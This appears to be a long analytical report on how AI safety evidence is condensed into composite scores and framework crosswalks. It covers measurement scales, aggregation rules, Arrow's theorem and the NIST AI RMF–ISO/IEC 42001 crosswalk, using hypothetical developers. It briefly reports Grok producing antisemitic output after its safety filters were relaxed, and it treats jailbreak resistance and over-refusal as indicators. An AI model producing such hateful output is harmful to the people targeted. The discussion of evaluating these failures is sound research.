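# What is lost when AI safety evidence is aggregated into scores and crosswalks

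## Safety evidence, scores and crosswalks

AI safety evidence is any information that bears on whether an AI system will cause harm, or whether the organisation behind it will notice and prevent that harm. It includes test results, company policies, audit reports, accident records and written arguments. Few of the people who must act on this evidence have time to read it, so they rely on condensed versions.

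Crosswalks and composite scores are two common ways to condense safety evidence. A crosswalk is a table that links items in one framework to items in another, so that an organisation can reuse its work on the first for the second. A composite score is one number computed from several indicators. An indicator is a single observed item, such as the share of harmful requests that a model refused. Both crosswalks and composite scores leave things out on purpose, and whether that does damage depends on who reads the result and what they want to do with it.

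### What each kind of evidence shows

Safety evidence sorts roughly into six kinds: promises, processes, measured behaviour, incidents, outside checks and arguments.

A promise is a developer's statement of what it intends to do. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has promised in its Responsible Scaling Policy to manage the risks of its more capable models. METR's *Published company policies*, an index from a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, lists version 1.0 from September 2023, version 3.0 from February 2026 and four revisions since then. Anyone relying on a promise therefore needs to know its date and version number. The promise also needs to be specific. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), which assessed the policies of twelve developers, found many commitments too vague for an outsider to tell whether the company had kept them.

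An organisation has a process in place when it has people and procedures to carry it out. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* gives the example of a platform that names an accountable owner for a high-risk recommendation system and documents who can approve a release. An organisation can promise a process well before it has one. In late 2025, METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* named six organisations, including Mistral AI and Zhipu AI, that had signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, a set of pledges from the 2024 AI summit in Seoul, but had not yet published a safety framework.

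Measured behaviour is what a particular model did under particular test conditions. The KaBLE benchmark tests whether language models can tell knowledge from mere belief, which matters if a patient tells a medical chatbot something false. Stanford HAI report that GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, scored 98.2% on tasks with true beliefs and 64.4% when the user held the false belief. (The average of those two figures is 81.3%, which describes neither task.)

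Incidents are harms, or near misses, that happened outside the laboratory. In July 2025 Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, produced antisemitic language and praise for Hitler shortly after an update relaxed its safety filters. Incident records have the advantage of describing real events, but they contain only what somebody noticed and reported, and the totals depend heavily on who counts them. The AI Incident Database, where human editors review each submission, recorded 362 incidents in 2025. The OECD's monitor, which automatically collects news stories in many languages, recorded 435 in January 2026 alone.

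An outside check is an examination by someone other than the developer. Kelley (2026) reported in *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform* that in July 2026 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) unveiled a platform that will grade models in selected areas on exclusive data. If developers have not seen the questions, they cannot have trained their models on the answers. What an outsider examines matters as much as their independence, since an auditor who inspects a company's procedures has not tested its model.

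The last kind is an argument, which connects other evidence to a conclusion. A developer might argue that its model cannot help a novice make a dangerous pathogen because the model failed tests on an essential step. The argument could be wrong even if the test results are accurate, for instance if the testers did not draw out the model's best performance. A safety case is a long, structured version of such an argument.

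These kinds of evidence are about different objects, so they can't be treated as different amounts of the same thing. A test result concerns a model that exists today, while a process may govern models that nobody has trained yet. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of failures in the evaluation of language models, separates the quality of a developer's governance from the robustness of its model's behaviour largely for this reason. One of its examples is legal protection for outside researchers who probe a model in good faith. This protection helps people check safety claims by making testing easier, but it isn't evidence that the model resists attack, and the survey recommends against scoring it that way.

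### Guidance, standard, law and company policy

Four instruments generate a good deal of this evidence, and much of the crosswalking goes on between them.

NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)*, released in January 2023, is voluntary guidance with four functions: Govern, Map, Measure and Manage. Govern applies across an organisation's risk management, while the other three can apply to a specific system. NIST is now revising the text.

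ISO/IEC 42001, published in December 2023, is an international standard that organisations can be certified against. It sets requirements for an AI management system, which is a set of policies, objectives and procedures, not software. ISO (2023) describes the standard as a way to manage risk across an organisation rather than to examine specific applications in detail. A companion standard, ISO/IEC 42006 (ISO, 2025), sets requirements for the firms that do the certifying.

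The EU AI Act bans some practices and places duties on high-risk AI systems, such as software that sorts job applications. According to the European Commission's *AI Act* page, those duties start in December 2027 for most listed uses and in August 2028 for AI inside regulated products. Separate rules, already in force, cover general-purpose models, which can perform a wide range of tasks. The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) is a voluntary way to demonstrate compliance with these rules, with chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security.

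Frontier safety frameworks are company policies that set out which dangerous capabilities a developer tests its most advanced models for and what it will do if it finds them. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) points out that the AI Act and a Californian statute, SB 53, increasingly require such documents. But the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) found no standardised external audits of whether companies follow their frameworks.

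*Bridging AI Risk Frameworks* (Dhiman, 2026) compares the AI RMF, the ISO standard and the Act partly by the evidence each produces. The last column below follows that comparison for those three.

| Instrument | Status | Addresses | Typical evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| NIST AI RMF | Guidance | An organisation (Govern); often a system (Map, Measure, Manage) | The organisation's own account of its alignment |
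| ISO/IEC 42001 | Certifiable standard | An organisation | Certificate and audit trail |
| EU AI Act | Law | Systems, by intended use; general-purpose models | Technical documentation, conformity assessment |
| Code of Practice | Voluntary code under the Act | General-purpose models | Model documentation, safety and copyright measures |
| Frontier safety frameworks | Company policy | A developer's most capable models | The published policy, the company's own tests |

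### Many inputs, one output

Crosswalks and composite scores can both map different bodies of evidence to the same output. A reader who sees only the output therefore cannot determine which evidence produced it.

With a score, it is possible to count how much disappears. Suppose an index averages six indicators, each on a scale from 1 to 5. There are 5⁶ = 15,625 possible sets of results. The six numbers can add up to anything from 6 to 30, so there are only 25 possible averages. An average of exactly 3 can arise in 1,751 different ways, including six middling results, and also three perfect results alongside three of the worst possible. No later calculation on the 3 will recover which it was. (Whether anyone may properly average such indicators in the first place depends on the type of scale and the rule for combining them.)

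A crosswalk also loses detail about the evidence. An organisation that has evidence it meets a requirement in one framework looks up the linked requirement in a second framework and marks that one as covered too. A thorough programme and a thin one get the same mark so long as both met the first requirement. The two requirements may also overlap without being equal, and many crosswalks do not state how they relate. NIST's *Crosswalk Documents* page has a dozen entries, with contributions from Microsoft, the governments of Singapore and Japan, and others, and NIST warns there that a listing does not imply that either document comprehensively covers the other.

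Dhiman objects that crosswalks flatten differences that no choice of vocabulary can remove. Under the AI Act, a system counts as high-risk largely because its intended use appears on a list. An assessment of the same system under the NIST framework considers the setting and might find quite modest risk. Both verdicts can be correct, and Dhiman argues that an organisation should record them side by side rather than average them. Dhiman also calls the mapping between the instruments many-to-many, since one clause can correspond to several articles and one article to several clauses. That describes how the provisions match up, but within a crosswalk different evidence can still lead to the same tick.

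Even a simple table can lose important information. A column headed "signed the Code of Practice" would show the same tick for Anthropic and xAI, although xAI signed only the safety and security chapter. The European Commission expects xAI to demonstrate compliance on transparency and copyright by other means.

### Two developers with the same score

Imagine two developers, Alder and Birch. An index rates each on four indicators from 0 to 100 and takes the plain average.

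| Indicator | Alder | Birch |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness of published safety policy | 90 | 40 |
| Quality of risk-management process | 80 | 50 |
| Harmful requests refused in ordinary use | 60 | 90 |
| Harmful requests refused under jailbreak | 30 | 80 |
| **Score** | **65** | **65** |

A jailbreak is a prompt written to get round a model's defences. Alder has an excellent policy but a model that gives way to seven jailbreaks in ten, while Birch has a sparse policy and a model that holds up well. Separate rows for ordinary use and for attack are realistic enough. Stanford HAI report that several leading models were rated "Good" or "Very Good" under standard use on AILuminate, a safety benchmark, and that every model did worse under jailbreak attempts.

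Suppose we apply a crosswalk to both companies. The first framework requires an organisation to have a written policy on AI risk, name somebody responsible, test its models for harmful output, and keep records of the results. Birch has a policy, though it is only two pages long. Alder tests diligently and keeps meticulous records, which show its model failing. Each company earns four ticks, and the crosswalk carries all four into the second framework. The ticks are accurate, but they record only that the companies do these things, while Alder and Birch differ in how well they do them and in what the tests found.

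Different weights would separate the two scores. If the index counted the two test results double, Birch would lead 72 to 58. But other pairs of quite different companies would then tie.

The score can also hide changes over time. If Alder's jailbreak result rose from 30 to 50 while a policy rewrite cut its policy indicator from 90 to 70, its score would stay at 65 and a reader of the index would conclude that nothing had happened. *EvalSafetyGap* argues that a single safety score hides why a system received it and makes comparisons across years brittle.

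### Who uses the summaries

Summaries can still be useful, because people without a score seldom read the underlying evidence carefully. More often, they rely on a brand name or recent news.

Buyers perhaps have the clearest need for scores and crosswalks. A hospital or mid-sized insurer that wants an AI product will rarely employ anyone who can interpret a jailbreak test, but it can ask vendors for a certificate or grade. In a survey by the AI Index and McKinsey, 59% of businesses named knowledge gaps as an obstacle to responsible AI work and 48% named budget. In the same survey, 36% said ISO/IEC 42001 influenced their practices and 33% said the NIST framework did, so a buyer may well meet both and want to know how they relate.

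Regulators have to treat many firms alike. In SB 53, the California legislature found that not all developers report in a way "that is consistent and sufficient", and it called for standardised reporting. *OmniCompliance-100K* (2026), a dataset of compliance cases, reproduces the passage. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC, 2026), which supervises national banks in the United States, gives its examiners a framework with illustrative risk tiers for judging banks' use of AI, which the document calls "Super Intelligence". A tier is also a summary, and an agency with a limited number of examiners needs a way to decide where they should look most closely.

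Investors want to compare companies whose products and documents have little in common, and journalists want a figure that readers can understand and follow from year to year. Both need developers to report comparable results, which developers mostly don't do. Stanford HAI looked at seven prominent models and found that nearly all their developers published scores on the standard capability tests, but most entries were empty for a list of responsible-AI tests. Only one model, Claude Opus 4.5, had results on more than two of the responsible-AI tests.

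The developers being assessed also use these summaries. A company that handles certification, internal risk management and legal compliance separately ends up with duplicate controls and inconsistent records, and a crosswalk lets it maintain one set. Developers also have a stake in how their rivals are assessed. When safety thresholds are not comparable, a company can justify a fast release while claiming commitments similar to its competitors', and *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* argues that the competitors then face pressure to match the weaker version. A common measure would make that harder, but it would also give every developer a target, which creates other problems.

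### Which decision does the lost distinction affect?

Every summary loses distinctions, so finding a missing one proves little. The loss matters when the missing distinction would have changed what somebody did. It doesn't affect a reader if all the bodies of evidence that could have produced the same summary would lead that reader to the same choice.

Suppose a hospital must pick a model for a public chatbot next month. Strangers will try to jailbreak it, so Birch's 50-point lead over Alder on jailbreak tests should almost settle the choice. The hospital most needs to know about this gap, but can't see it in the score of 65 that both models share.

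A regulator planning for the much more capable models of two years from now might favor Alder instead. Both companies will probably have retired their current models by then, and Alder's procedures may still apply to the new ones, while Birch's test results will not. This inference is weaker than the hospital's because it assumes that Alder will keep its policy and follow it. But the regulator cannot assess the inference at all from the score or the ticks.

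A procurement officer who wants to narrow forty vendors to ten for closer study might discard every vendor with an average below 50. Alder and Birch would both stay in, as they should. The average loses nothing that matters to this choice, provided that somebody keeps the four separate figures for the next round.

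## When different measurements can be combined into one number

The procurement officer who discards every vendor with an average below 50 assumes that the average is meaningful. Alder's average of 65 combines reviewers' ratings of a policy and a process with two percentages from tests. That result may depend partly on the numerical scales chosen for the four figures, and measurement theory offers a way to check whether it does.

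### What survives a change of scale

*Statistics and Theory of Measurement* (1996) explains that the psychologist S. S. Stevens defined each type of scale by the changes that turn one valid set of numbers into another, such as converting lengths from inches to centimetres. It also explains that he argued people should use only statistics that those changes leave intact. The examples and averages below come from Stevens's own table, which *S. S. Stevens Revisited* reproduces.

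| Scale | Permitted changes | Example | Average it allows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nominal | Any relabelling that keeps different things different | Numbers on players' shirts | Mode |
| Ordinal | Any change that keeps the order | Hardness of minerals | Median |
| Interval | Multiplying by a positive constant, adding any constant | Temperature in Celsius | Arithmetic mean |
| Ratio | Multiplying by a positive constant | Length | Geometric mean |

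Each type also allows the averages in the rows above it.

A claim is meaningful, in the technical sense, only if it stays true under every permitted change of scale, such as converting Celsius to Fahrenheit. "Today is warmer than yesterday" is meaningful because it stays true after any such change, but "today's 20°C is twice as hot as yesterday's 10°C" is not, because the same temperatures in Fahrenheit are 68 and 50.

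Letter grades are ordinal. Suppose company X gets an A for governance and a D for testing, while company Y gets a B and a C. With the usual coding of 4, 3, 2 and 1, both average 2.5. But any numbers that fall from A to D respect the order equally well:

| Coding of A, B, C, D | X (A and D) | Y (B and C) | Ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4, 3, 2, 1 | 2.5 | 2.5 | Neither |
| 6, 3, 2, 1 | 3.5 | 2.5 | X |
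| 4, 3, 2, 0 | 2.0 | 2.5 | Y |

X has the higher average exactly when the gap between A and B is larger than the gap between C and D, and an ordinal scale contains no information about the size of gaps. So neither "X has the higher average" nor "X and Y are equal" is meaningful here. Some comparisons hold under every coding. For example, a company with an A and a B always beats Y because it does better in both subjects.

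The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that grades AI companies, averages letter grades in its AI Safety Index. Averaging letters requires coding them as numbers, and a rater can always pick one coding and publish it. A rater who spaces the grades evenly is judging that moving from D to C is worth as much as moving from B to A, and should give readers a reason for that judgement.

Percentages support some comparisons that grades don't. If one model refused 80 out of 100 harmful prompts and another refused 40, the first refused twice as many, but it isn't necessarily twice as safe. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (Yu, Engelmann and colleagues, 2026) points out that halving a toxicity score need not halve the harm. The paper reviewed 210 safety benchmarks and found that 79% relied mainly or only on pass/fail proportions. Only 36 distinguished levels of severity, and 14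 of those gave a principled justification for the levels.

Many statisticians think Stevens's rule is too strict, since an average of ordinal grades may still predict something useful. That is a fair point, but showing that an average is predictive requires evidence beyond the grades themselves.

### When adding is legitimate

Adding measurements can sometimes be justified even when they have no natural units. R. Duncan Luce and John Tukey showed how in 1964, with a theory called additive conjoint measurement. Suppose an assessor only ranks AI systems, which differ in their resistance to jailbreaks and in how closely somebody monitors their use. If the rankings satisfy certain consistency conditions, we can assign a number to each level of resistance and each level of monitoring so that the higher-ranked system always has the larger sum.

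Fitting together involves two main conditions. The first is independence, which means that if high resistance beats medium resistance when monitoring is poor, it must also do so when monitoring is good. The second is double cancellation, which involves three levels of resistance (a, b and c) and three levels of monitoring (x, y and z). If (a, y) is at least as good as (b, x), and (b, z) is at least as good as (c, y), then (a, z) must be at least as good as (c, x). Any additive score obeys this, because adding the two comparisons puts b and y on both sides, where they cancel. The theory also needs some technical conditions, for example that a change in one attribute can always offset a change in the other. When all these conditions hold, the numbers form interval scales with a common unit, which the letter grades lacked.

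The usual test for whether three or more indicators can be combined into one number is mutual preferential independence, which requires that the rate at which someone would trade one indicator for another does not depend on the levels of the rest. The test goes back to the economist Gérard Debreu and to Ralph Keeney and Howard Raiffa's work on decisions with several objectives. The OECD's *Handbook on Constructing Composite Indicators* (2008), a manual for people who build national indices, calls this requirement "a very strong condition". One of its counterexamples is from ecology, where several acidifying pollutants together damage plants much more than the sum of their separate effects.

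AI safety has a similar problem, because the value of a safeguard depends on what it guards. Imagine a developer choosing between two filters for a model:

- The strict filter stops 90% of jailbreaks, and lets the model answer 80% of legitimate questions.
- The loose filter stops 60% of jailbreaks, and lets the model answer 95% of legitimate questions.

If the model can provide no more information about pathogens than a school textbook, successful jailbreaks give an attacker very little, and the loose filter is the better choice. If the model could guide a novice through making a pathogen, most people would want the strict one. An additive score with fixed weights can't produce both rankings, because moving from the loose filter to the strict one adds 30 points of resistance and removes 15 points of usefulness, and the net effect on the score is the same whatever the model's capabilities.

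A developer can avoid this problem by estimating the expected harm directly, multiplying how often attacks succeed by the harm a successful attack makes possible. A safety case that assigns probabilities to its steps must combine them using the rules of probability rather than weights. Alternatively, the developer can set different requirements for different levels of capability, which is roughly how frontier safety frameworks work.

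### Weights are rates of exchange

In an additive score, the weights set how much of a gain on one indicator makes up for a loss on another. If the score is w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, one extra point of x₁ makes up for a loss of w₁/w₂ points of x₂. People who choose weights for an index usually mistake them for statements of how important each indicator is.

Suppose an index takes the percentage of jailbreaks that a model resists and subtracts one point for each hour its developer needs to fix a reported flaw. If somebody converts the delays to days, the weight on them has to rise from 1 to 24 to keep the ranking the same, even though nobody has changed their mind about how much fast repairs matter.

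The OECD illustrates the confusion with the United Nations' Technology Achievement Index. Under equal weights, a country could give up 2% of its patents, increase its electricity consumption by 2%, and keep the same score. Few people who thought patents and electricity were "equally important" would have agreed to that trade.

### Four rules applied to the same figures

Whether one result should make up for another depends on the aggregation rule. We now add a third developer, Cedar, to Alder and Birch. Cedar scores 62 on all four indicators, which are in the same order as before: policy, process, refusals in ordinary use and refusals under jailbreak.

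| | Alder | Birch | Cedar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indicators | 90, 80, 60, 30 | 40, 50, 90, 80 | 62, 62, 62, 62 |
| Arithmetic mean | 65 | 65 | 62 |
| Geometric mean | 60 | 61.6 | 62 |
| Minimum | 30 | 40 | 62 |
| Threshold: at least 50 on each | Fail | Fail | Pass |

Cedar is last by the arithmetic mean and first by every other rule.

The arithmetic mean is fully compensatory, because a ten-point gain on one indicator offsets a ten-point loss on any other. The geometric mean, which for four indicators is the fourth root of their product, is also compensatory, but offsetting a low result takes larger gains elsewhere. In an example from the OECD, one country scores 21, 1, 1 and 1 and another scores 6 on all four indicators. Both have an arithmetic mean of 6, but the first country's geometric mean is only 2.14. Raising one of its 1s to 2 would increase its geometric mean by 19%, while a one-point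 gain on any indicator would increase the second country's by 4%. A developer that wanted a better geometric mean would therefore have most reason to work on its weakest area.

The geometric mean doesn't solve the problem of the two filters, though. Its logarithm is a sum, so it needs the same independence between indicators.

The minimum and the threshold are non-compensatory, meaning that a high score on one measure can't make up for a low score on another. Under the minimum, Alder gains nothing from perfecting its policy until it deals with jailbreaks. That may be appropriate for hazards where a single weakness is enough to cause harm, but it also means one noisy test can determine the overall score. A threshold discards even more information. If the cutoff is 50, a score of 49 fails, 50 passes, and 100 counts the same as 51.

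These rules have different data requirements. The OECD, drawing on work by the economists Udo Ebert and Heinz Welsch, explains that arithmetic means require interval scales with a common unit. Geometric means can combine ratio scales in different units if every value is above zero. Taking the minimum requires only that scores can be ranked, but the ranking must hold across indicators, so somebody has to decide, for example, that a 40 for policy is worse than a 50 for process. Separate thresholds don't require a ranking across indicators. For purely ordinal evidence, they assume the least of any rule in the table, although all the judgement then goes into choosing the cut-offs.

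### When another model joins the pool

Indices often bring indicators to a common scale by comparing each model with the others in the pool. Under min-max normalisation, the worst model on an indicator gets 0, the best gets 1 and the rest fall in between in proportion. This scaling determines how large a gain on one indicator is needed to offset a loss on another. In the example below, the pool starts with three models, and then a fourth, Hazel, joins.

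| Model | Harmful requests refused (%) | Private data withheld (%) | Score before Hazel | Score after Hazel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elm | 80 | 60 | 0.75 | 0.88 |
| Fir | 65 | 80 | 0.81 | 0.81 |
| Gorse | 40 | 40 | 0 | 0.25 |
| Hazel | 40 | 0 | | 0 |

Fir leads until Hazel is added. Hazel comes last on the privacy test and ties for last on the other, and adding it puts Elm in front, even though Elm's and Fir's scores are the same as before. Hazel's result widens the range on the privacy test from 40–80 to 0–80, so Fir's 20-point advantage there counts for half as much.

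Normalising by the pool's mean and standard deviation has the same weakness. An index can avoid it by fixing the end points in advance, for instance at 0 and 100 for every percentage, but someone then has to justify those end points.

### Rankings and Arrow's theorem

Using only ranks also avoids arguments about units. Each test ranks the models, and the benchmark combines the rankings. This is formally the same problem as an election, with tests as voters and models as candidates. The economist Kenneth Arrow proved in 1950 that this problem has no fully satisfactory solution.

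Zhang and Hardt (2024), in *Inherent Trade-Offs between Diversity and Stability in Multi-Task Benchmarks*, restated the theorem for benchmarks. With at least three tasks and three models, no method of turning the tasks' rankings into one overall ranking can meet all of these conditions:

- No single task always dictates the result.
- If every task puts one model above another, so does the overall ranking.
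- The order of two models depends only on how the tasks order those two.
- The method works for every possible pattern of rankings.

Many leaderboards violate the third condition because they rank models by win rate, the share of comparisons with other models that each one wins. In an example from Zhang and Hardt, the order of three models is 1, 2, 3 on four tasks, 2, 3, 1 on three tasks, and 3, 1, 2 on two tasks. Models 1 and 2 tie with ten wins each, and model 3 has seven. When a fourth model is added, the orders become 1, 2, 4, 3 on the first four tasks, 2, 4, 3, 1 on the next three, and 3, 1, 2, 4 on the last two. Model 2 now has 19 wins and model 1 has 16, even though the original three models are still in the same order on every task.

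Removing the last-place country from a ranking can even reverse the order of the others. The OECD gives an example from the decision theorist Peter Fishburn, in which four countries are ranked on seven indicators and scored with a points system that gives the same order as win rates. The totals are 13, 12, 11 and 6. When the last-place country is removed and the points are recounted, the other three score 6, 7 and 8 respectively.

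Zhang and Hardt tested how far real rankings could move. They took the top fifth of models on eleven rank-based benchmarks and searched for the weaker models that, when added, would most change the order of that top fifth. On more than half of the benchmarks, some model moved by at least half the length of the ranking. Because they searched for the worst case, this is evidence of what could happen, or what someone could arrange, not what usually happens.

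Zhang and Hardt note that Arrow's theorem does not cover benchmarks that average actual scores. They tested seven of those in a different way, by replacing some of a task's correct answers with random ones. This pulls every model's score on the task towards chance by the same proportion, which is equivalent to giving the task less weight. The overall rankings changed again, and they changed most on benchmarks where the ranking of models differed most from task to task (the correlation was 0.96 on one measure of change and 0.77 on another). A benchmark of near-identical tasks will produce stable rankings, but it measures little more than one task would.

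In *Beyond Arrow*, Gordienko, Jansen and colleagues (2026) compared pairs of language models by majority vote, with accuracy, speed and output length each counting as one vote. They used results from MMLU, a test covering 57 academic subjects. In formal logic, GPT-4 beat Qwen1.5, Qwen1.5 beat GPT-3.5 and GPT-3.5 beat GPT-4, so majority voting produced no best model. They found such a cycle in 51 of the subjects by searching through sets of three metrics. When they ranked models by average position instead, adding one more model reversed the order of two others in 44 subjects.

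But their main result is more hopeful, because Arrow's theorem is about methods that must handle every possible pattern of rankings, and real metrics don't produce every pattern. Suppose the models can be put in a line, perhaps from small and fast to large and accurate, so that each metric ranks one point on the line highest and ranks models lower the further they are from it in either direction. Majority voting among the metrics then gives a consistent ranking. Gordienko and colleagues found that this pattern held for all 57 subjects in 1,426 of the 3,486 combinations of models and metrics they tried. Those metrics measured accuracy and efficiency. Whether safety tests follow the same pattern is an open question that a benchmark's owner could check.

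A safety rater can also avoid Arrow's impossibility theorem by using how far apart the scores are as well as their ranks, if a point means the same on each test. If it doesn't, the rater could publish only the comparisons on which all the tests agree.

### Do the indicators share a cause?

Composites come in two kinds, and each needs a different defence.

In a reflective composite, the indicators share a cause. If a model has a general tendency to refuse harmful requests, that tendency should show up in its answers to twenty different harmful prompts. The prompts are roughly interchangeable, and their results should correlate. Averaging the results cancels some of the noise, and dropping one prompt does not change the construct being measured.

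In a formative composite, the indicators define the index. A company safety score might consist of policy, testing and incident reporting because its makers define safety as those three things. A company with a good policy need not also report incidents well. If the makers drop incident reporting, they are measuring something else.

So low correlations are bad news for a reflective composite and no objection at all to a formative one. They can also depend on how finely one looks. *Harbor Adapters and Harbor-Index* (2026), which examined benchmarks for AI agents, found that a single statistical component explained 67.1% of the variance in results across benchmarks, but 32.0% across individual tasks. An index of whole benchmarks could look much more like the product of one underlying ability than the same tests do up close. (Similar tests exist for safety benchmarks, including those that make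 up the HELM Safety suite.)

High correlations between indicators do not justify a formative index. They may indicate double counting, although the OECD warns against using statistics alone to decide whether they do. In one index of electronic business, the share of firms using the internet and the share with a website had a correlation of 0.88, and someone still had to judge whether the two indicators measured the same aspect of the subject.

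A formative index needs a defence of its weights, even if they are equal. If an index has eight indicators for governance and two for model behaviour, weighting all ten equally gives governance 80% of the total weight. Index developers commonly ask experts to set the weights, often by dividing a fixed number of points among the indicators. The OECD cautions that experts may then give the most points to whatever they think governments should act on next. It would be better to ask them about trade-offs, such as how much policy quality they would give up for ten more points of jailbreak resistance, because the weights set these trade-offs in the index.

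Data on real use can sometimes supply some of the weights needed to combine measurements. For each category of harmful request, Yu and colleagues propose multiplying the share that a model fails to refuse by how common such requests are in real use. Adding the results across categories estimates how many harmful answers people will get per query, a real quantity with a natural unit. Weighting each category by severity as well would bring the sum closer to measuring harm, but records of user requests don't determine how many insults are as bad as one bomb recipe.

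### Testing how much the choices matter

An index maker who can't justify every choice can at least test which choices affect the result. The OECD does this for the Technology Achievement Index, which combines eight indicators. With equal weights throughout, South Korea ranks fifth by the arithmetic mean, ninth by a non-compensatory method and sixteenth by the geometric mean. It had many patents but very low figures for internet diffusion and royalties from abroad, and low figures reduce a geometric mean more than an arithmetic one.

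Changing one choice at a time can miss the effects of combinations, so the handbook recommends a Monte Carlo analysis, which means recomputing the index many times with choices drawn at random. The normalisation method, weighting method and aggregation rule vary between runs, and a run may leave out one indicator. If the weighting method needs expert judgement, the run uses weights from one of twenty experts. This gives a range of ranks for each country. On average, countries moved almost three places from their published positions. About a quarter of the variation in this average shift came from the aggregation rule alone and about half from interactions between the choices, while the normalisation method hardly mattered. The handbook concluded that if the experts really disagreed that much about how to build the index, it was not a robust measure of technology achievement. The ranks varied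 much less when the analysts used an arithmetic mean as the aggregation rule in every run.

A safety index could publish ranges of this kind, though they would be wide for our three developers. Birch leads when the two tests count double, and Alder leads with 72 when policy and process count double. Cedar leads when policy and jailbreaks each get half the weight, with 62 to the others' 60. A reader who saw that any of the three could come first would know not to rely much on the order.

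However, sensitivity analysis only tests the alternatives its designers included. If every version of an index ignores incident reporting, the ranks may be stable across versions and still not measure safety, which is a problem of construct validity.

### The case for simple scores

Simple averages have fared badly so far in this report, but many of the alternatives are worse. *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* (Dawes, 1979) compares crude scores with expert judgement. A proper linear model is a weighted sum whose weights are fitted to known outcomes. An improper one gets its weights some other way, and the simplest kind puts the indicators on a common scale and weights them equally.

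Dawes summarised five comparisons. Each figure below is a correlation between predictions and what actually happened, so 1 would be perfect.

| What people tried to predict | Average judge | Equal weights | Fitted weights, on new cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whether patients were psychotic or neurotic | 0.28 | 0.34 | 0.46 |
| Illinois students' grades (judges in Illinois) | 0.33 | 0.60 | 0.57 |
| The same grades (judges in Oregon) | 0.37 | 0.60 | 0.57 |
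| Lecturers' later ratings of Oregon students | 0.19 | 0.48 | 0.38 |
| Values that experimenters gave to ellipses | 0.84 | 0.97 | |

Equal weights beat the average judge every time, and beat fitted weights in three of the four cases where Dawes could compare them. Dawes argues that people are good at knowing what to look for but bad at combining what they find. Fitted weights are unreliable without about 15 or 20 observations per indicator, so an index of a dozen AI companies has too few to fit even one weight reliably.

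The exact weights also matter less than one might expect. If X and Y are uncorrelated, then X + 2Y and 2X + Y still have a correlation of 0.80. The indicators don't have to meet the strict conditions for an additive score either. The experimenters computed the ellipses' values by multiplying their features in pairs, so no sum could match them exactly, yet an equally weighted sum still had a correlation of 0.97 with those values. I think this is the best answer to the claim that measurement theory forbids simple scores.

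Indicators can be combined into one number only if higher values on each one point towards a better outcome whatever the others show, although the size of the effect may vary. Some safety indicators don't meet this condition. A company that reports more incidents may have more accidents or may just be more honest. Refusing more requests makes a model safer only until it starts refusing people who need help.

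The indicators should not be negatively correlated either. If X and Y have a correlation of −0.8, then X + 2Y and 2X + Y are uncorrelated, so two reasonable people who chose slightly different weights would produce unrelated rankings. Alder and Birch are like this, since each is strong where the other is weak.

All five comparisons also had an outcome that somebody could measure, which AI safety mostly lacks because nobody has observed the worst harms. Dawes argued for using equal weights even without a measurable outcome, provided that people know which direction each indicator points. One example was a dispute in Denver over police ammunition. Officials could not agree how to weigh a bullet's stopping power against the risks of serious injury and of harm to bystanders, so two researchers weighted all three equally. They found a bullet that had more stopping power than the existing one and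 was less likely to injure people, and the city adopted it. But a bullet that is better on every count would beat the old one under any positive weights, so the case is weak evidence for equal weights.

Dawes also assumed that most social decisions are comparative, such as choosing the best applicants for a fixed number of places. The procurement officer cutting forty vendors to ten is making that kind of decision, and an equally weighted average of sensible indicators will probably serve better than a hunch. A ranking isn't enough for a developer deciding whether to release a model, because a score could rank every model on the market correctly and the top one might still be too dangerous to release.

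## The NIST crosswalk to ISO/IEC 42001

Readers can check the formula behind an average, but a crosswalk often contains only pairs of items, and readers have to guess what each pair means. In *Mapping Relationships Between Documentary Standards, Regulations, Frameworks, and Guidelines*, a NIST guide for people who make such tables, Scarfone, Souppaya and Fagan (2024) point out that many mappings never state how two items relate. In one of their examples, a mapping links a control on "Identity Governance" in a cybersecurity standard to NIST's control on "Account Management". The two controls might be equivalent or overlap, or one might be part of the other, a prerequisite for it, or a way to help achieve it.

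### Four styles of mapping

The guide defines four styles:

| Style | What each row records | Relation types |
|---|---|---|
| Concept crosswalk | Only that two items have something to do with each other | None |
| Supportive | Whether one item helps to achieve the other | Supports, is supported by, identical, equivalent, contrary, no relationship |
| Set theory | How far the contents of two items overlap | Subset of, superset of, equal, intersects with, no relationship |
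| Structural | Where an item sits in a hierarchy | Parent-child |

In a supportive mapping, "supports" can carry an extra label. "Example of" means the first item is one of several ways to achieve the second. "Integral to" means the first is a necessary part of the second. "Precedes" means the first must be in place before the second but is not part of it.

A set theory mapping also states whether its rationale is wording, meaning or effect, and this choice can change the result. Two NIST frameworks contain almost the same sentence about managing identities and credentials, except that one refers to "users" and the other to "individuals". The sentences only intersect when compared by wording, because each contains a word the other lacks, but they are equal in meaning if both documents use the two words for the same people.

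By these definitions, the crosswalk from the AI RMF to ISO/IEC 42001 is a concept crosswalk, the least informative of the four types. NIST wrote the guide for cybersecurity and privacy, so applying its other relation types to AI requirements is an analysis, not NIST's own reading of those requirements.

### What the links mean

NIST hosts the crosswalk but names Microsoft as its provider. The left column lists all 72 of the AI RMF's most detailed items, such as Measure 2.6, and the right column lists the corresponding parts of the ISO standard. Every item has at least one counterpart, and the crosswalk contains about 280 links.

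Under Measure 2.6, an organisation regularly evaluates its AI system for safety risks and demonstrates that the system is safe, that the remaining risk is within the organisation's tolerance, and that the system can fail safely. The crosswalk lists four ISO counterparts, covering event logs, monitoring, verification and validation, and risk assessment. All four support Measure 2.6 in the guide's sense, but they are activities and Measure 2.6 describes a result. Alder, the imaginary developer whose meticulous records showed that seven in ten jailbreaks worked on its model, could have done all four without demonstrating that the model was safe.

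The standard's wording confirms this. The Bureau of Indian Standards' *Information Technology — Artificial Intelligence — Management System* (2024) is a national edition of ISO/IEC 42001 with the same text. Its guidance on verification recommends that organisations test a system against criteria they set themselves. If the system falls short, they can reconsider its performance requirements or its intended use.

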